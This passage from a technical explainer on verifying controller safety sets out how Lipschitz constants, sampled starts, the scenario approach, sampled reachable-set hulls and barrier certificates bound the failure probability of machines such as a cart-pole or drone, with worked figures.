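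Reducing the allowance L · r to 0.02 requires r = 0.02/890, which takes about 22,250 evenly spaced starts. With four coordinates, the same spacing takes 22,250⁴, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ starts. A computer that checked a billion starts per second would need almost eight years. If L refers to straight-line distance, keeping the allowance at 0.02 takes 16 times as many starts, because the centre of a four-dimensional grid cell is twice as far from the corners as from the faces.

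L has to be proved, because an estimate based on the largest slope between sampled starts can only err by being too low. On the grid of 500, every bound is 0.03, so the estimated slope is 0 and the estimated worst case is 0.03. No sample landed on the tent, so the estimate leaves out the tent's slope, and the verifier needs L to account for regions like this that the samples miss.

### Where a Lipschitz constant comes from, and when there is none

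Noise can provide such a constant L. Suppose the next state is f(x) plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, where f describes the machine and its controller together. Suppose also that f stretches distances by at most a factor K. Two such bell curves with centres a distance d apart give any event probabilities that differ by at most 0.4 · d/σ. After one step, two safe starts a distance d apart have bell curves with centres at most K · d apart, so L = 0.4 · K/σ works for any horizon. With K = 1, noise of 0.08 gives L = 5, and noise of 0.00045 gives about 890.

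Without noise, p is 0 or 1 and jumps wherever safe starts border unsafe ones, so it has no Lipschitz constant unless p is the same everywhere. The verifier can instead use a safety margin, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run. If the margin at a checked start exceeds L · r, where L is now the margin's Lipschitz constant, every start within r is also safe. But L can grow with the horizon. If each step can stretch distances by 5%, the best constant this bound guarantees for a 500-step cart-pole run is 1.05⁵⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁰. A controller that provably pulls neighbouring runs together avoids this growth.

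Many controllers are also discontinuous. The cart-pole controller pushes left or right with a fixed force, so two initial states on either side of its switching boundary get opposite pushes, however close together they are. In one collision that Bak and Tran found, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact. At that moment the angle to the intruder wrapped from −π to π, which changed the network's input abruptly although the aircraft had hardly moved. Bak and Tran consider this a strong candidate for the cause. Physical contact has a similar effect, because a robot that clips a kerb moves very differently afterwards from one that just misses it. A verifier can sometimes split X0 along such boundaries and use a separate L on each side, but only if their locations are known.

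### From a violating fraction to a worst case

Random sampling bounds the violating fraction of starts by ε. With a Lipschitz constant L, this also bounds the worst case. Suppose every ball of radius r around a start in X0 has probability greater than ε under the sampling distribution. The violating starts have total probability at most ε, so they cannot fill any such ball. Every start x therefore has a passing start y within r, with b(y) ≤ α, so p(x) ≤ α + L · r. The verifier does not have to identify y to use this bound.

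For uniform draws from [0, 1], the smallest balls are at the two ends, where a ball of radius r has probability r. So r only has to exceed ε, and the limit is α + L · ε. After 299 draws with no bound above 0.03, the verifier has ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence. If L = 5, the worst case is at most 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. With this L, a spike from 0.01 to 0.90 would have to be at least 0.356 wide, and 299 draws would almost certainly hit it. If L = 890, the formula gives 8.93, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

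The table gives the number of starts needed for an allowance of 0.02 when X0 is an interval or cube with sides of length 1. The counts for random draws are for 95% confidence, and α is the largest sampled bound.

| | Grid, one coordinate | Random, one coordinate | Grid, four coordinates | Random, four coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 5 | 125 | 748 | 3.9 billion | 38 billion |
| L = 890 | 22,250 | 133,000 | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ |

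The grid needs fewer starts, and its result doesn't depend on a random draw. A verifier who drew starts at random and kept their coordinates can also measure r directly and use the earlier formula, which doesn't involve β. For 299 uniform draws, r is typically about 0.01, so the result is about the same. The conversion from a fraction is mainly useful when the individual starts are unavailable, or when the sampled claim concerns a fitted solution rather than a list of starts.

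Optimisation researchers proved the general version for fitted solutions. *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* approaches it from the other side. If a constraint is exceeded by a large amount somewhere, a Lipschitz constant forces it to be exceeded nearby as well, and this whole neighbourhood must fit within the permitted fraction ε. The paper gives figures for a problem with ten unknowns, an uncertain quantity in a ball of radius 1, L = 1 and 99% confidence:

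| Samples | ε | Worst violation, 3 coordinates | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,083 | 0.009 | 0.283 | 0.752 | 0.963 |
| 18,779 | 0.001 | 0.135 | 0.584 | 0.833 |

Taking nine times as many samples halves the limit with three coordinates but lowers it by only 14% with 20 coordinates. The limit on the violating fraction is the same in all three cases.

Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, extend the result to uncertain quantities with infinitely many coordinates, such as a disturbance that varies over time. They bound the gap between the optimum for the sampled constraints and the optimum for all of them. They also show why some allowance is unavoidable, using an example where the true solution is 0 and the sampled solution is the smallest number drawn. That number is almost surely above 0, so the sampled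 solution breaks some constraint however many samples there are, though the violation shrinks as samples are added.

The required number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension of the set from which the samples come. In one power-grid example, each disturbance is a whole curve over four seconds, but a single number between 0 and 1 determines its shape. The probability that a sample falls in a ball is therefore proportional to the ball's radius, as on an interval. A drone's state may have 12 coordinates, but if the drone always starts level and at rest, with a fixed heading, somewhere on a flat landing pad, its initial set is two-dimensional.

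### Enclosing every run

Sampled runs can also bound the set of states the machine may reach. In *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021) draw M starts, run the machine from each and take the convex hull of the end states, the smallest convex set containing them. They then pad the hull on all sides by ε, which here is a distance rather than a fraction of starts. If the padded hull contains every reachable state and misses the obstacles, every start is safe at that time step.

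Their theorem covers machines without noise and depends on two assumptions. The end state must change by at most L per unit of distance between starts, and the edge of the reachable set must come from starts on the edge of X0. The proof then needs samples only near that edge. Cover the edge of X0 with D balls of radius ε/(2L), and let Λ be the smallest probability that a draw lands in a given ball. All M draws miss that ball with probability at most (1 − Λ)ᴹ, so at least one of the D balls stays empty with probability at most

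D · (1 − Λ)ᴹ.

Otherwise, every start on the edge is within ε/L of a sampled start, and the two end states are at most ε apart, so the padding covers the difference.

Lew and colleagues tested the method on a machine with linear dynamics, two coordinates and a small neural controller. With L = 1 and ε = 0.02, they calculated that 1,400 draws from the edge of the initial rectangle are enough for 99.99% confidence. For example, the formula gives this figure for a rectangle with a perimeter of 2. About 100 balls of radius 0.01 cover its edge, and each draw has at least a 1% chance of landing in any given ball, so the chance that some ball gets no draws is at most about 100 · 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, or 0.00008. A formal method that bounds the network's output directly needed no confidence level, but its sets, unlike the sampled sets, became looser as the run got longer.

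The same sample can be used for several time steps without correcting the confidence, as long as L and the assumption about the edges hold at every step, because the only random event is whether every ball contains a sampled initial state. Smith and colleagues' drone certificate did not allow this.

The assumption about edges can fail. In the small example, the edge of X0 is the two points 0 and 1, where p is 0.01. If the method treated p as the machine's output, samples from the edge would enclose only values near 0.01 and miss the tent in the middle. A neural controller with a fault in the middle of its operating range could cause the same failure. Sampling the whole initial set does not need this assumption, but it requires enough balls to cover the interior as well.

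### Barrier certificates

The routes so far divide or sample the starts. A barrier certificate covers them all with one function B, which assigns a level of danger to every state. The stochastic version in Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, has these conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at most 1 at every start in X0.
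- B is at least λ at every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1.
- From any state, the expected value of B one step later is at most c higher than its current value.

If all four hold, then for every start x in X0 and a horizon of H steps,

p(x) ≤ (1 + c · H) / λ.

To prove this, we follow a run from x and stop it as soon as it becomes unsafe. B starts at 1 or less and rises by at most c per step on average, so its expected final value is at most 1 + c · H. Failed runs end with B at λ or more, and the others end with B at 0 or more, so the expected final value is also at least λ · p(x). Therefore p(x) is at most (1 + c · H)/λ. With λ = 50, c = 0.001 and the cart-pole's 500 steps, every start has a failure probability of at most 0.03. Using B(x) instead of 1 in the argument gives each start its own bound, (B(x) + c · H)/λ, so a certificate also provides a map of how the bound varies across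 initial states.

In the small example, suppose the machine moves to an unsafe state with probability p(x) on its first step and otherwise to a state that is safe forever. Let B be λ at the unsafe state, 0 at the safe state and λ · p(x) at each start. The last condition then holds with c = 0. Since B may not exceed 1 at x = 0.4, λ can be at most 1/0.90. The certified bound is therefore 0.90, which is the exact worst case.

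The conditions must hold at every state, not just the sampled ones. A verifier whose samples miss the tent might set B to 1 at every start and λ to 100. These values satisfy the conditions at each sampled start and suggest a worst case of 0.01, but the conditions fail at x = 0.4, where B is 1 and its expected next value is 90.

Each condition involves at most one step, so the proof never has to follow a set of states through a long run. For a polynomial B, the computation required also grows more slowly with dimension than the size of a grid does. A polynomial of degree 4 has 70 coefficients in four coordinates and 1,820 in twelve. However, a complicated machine may need a higher degree, and proving the conditions everywhere requires the machine's equations.

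Salamati and colleagues consider machines whose equations are unknown. They sample states, observe several next steps from each and look for a polynomial that satisfies the conditions on the sample. They extend the conditions to all states using the result of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, which requires the sampled conditions to hold by a margin large enough to cover the Lipschitz allowance. The number of samples needed therefore grows steeply with dimension, as in the earlier method that Rickard and colleagues compared with their own.

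If the search for a certificate fails, the machine may still be safe. Samari and colleagues stress that barrier conditions for nonlinear systems are usually sufficient but not necessary. They also describe the k-inductive certificate, a relaxed version that is easier to find because B may rise by a limited amount at single steps as long as it has no net rise over any k consecutive steps.

Xue and Ong's theorem of August 2026 covers machines that must reach a target safely, with no time limit. It guarantees that a certificate exists for the whole initial set if the success probability exceeds a threshold θ at every start and the theorem's other conditions hold. Unlike B, their certificate v bounds the success probability from below. It is at least θ on X0, at most 1 on the target and at most 0 outside the safe set. Everywhere else it is at most γ times its expected next value, for a discount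 factor γ below 1. If we follow a run from x as before, successful runs contribute at most 1 to v(x), runs that leave the safe set contribute at most 0, and the discount shrinks the contribution of runs that go on forever to zero. The success probability from x is therefore at least v(x), which is at least θ for every x in X0.

The theorem requires a closed and bounded initial set so that one γ can work for every start. Suppose X0 contains every x above 0 up to 1. This set isn't closed because it lacks the end point 0. If a machine always succeeds but needs about 1/x steps from a start x, its discounted success γ^(1/x) exceeds one half only if γ exceeds 0.5ˣ. This bound approaches 1 as x approaches 0, so no single γ below 1 works for every start.

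The theorem also requires continuous dynamics, which excludes most controllers that switch between fixed actions, including the one for the cart and pole. It guarantees only a bounded function, which need not be a polynomial or a small neural network, so a search limited to those two forms can still fail when a certificate exists.
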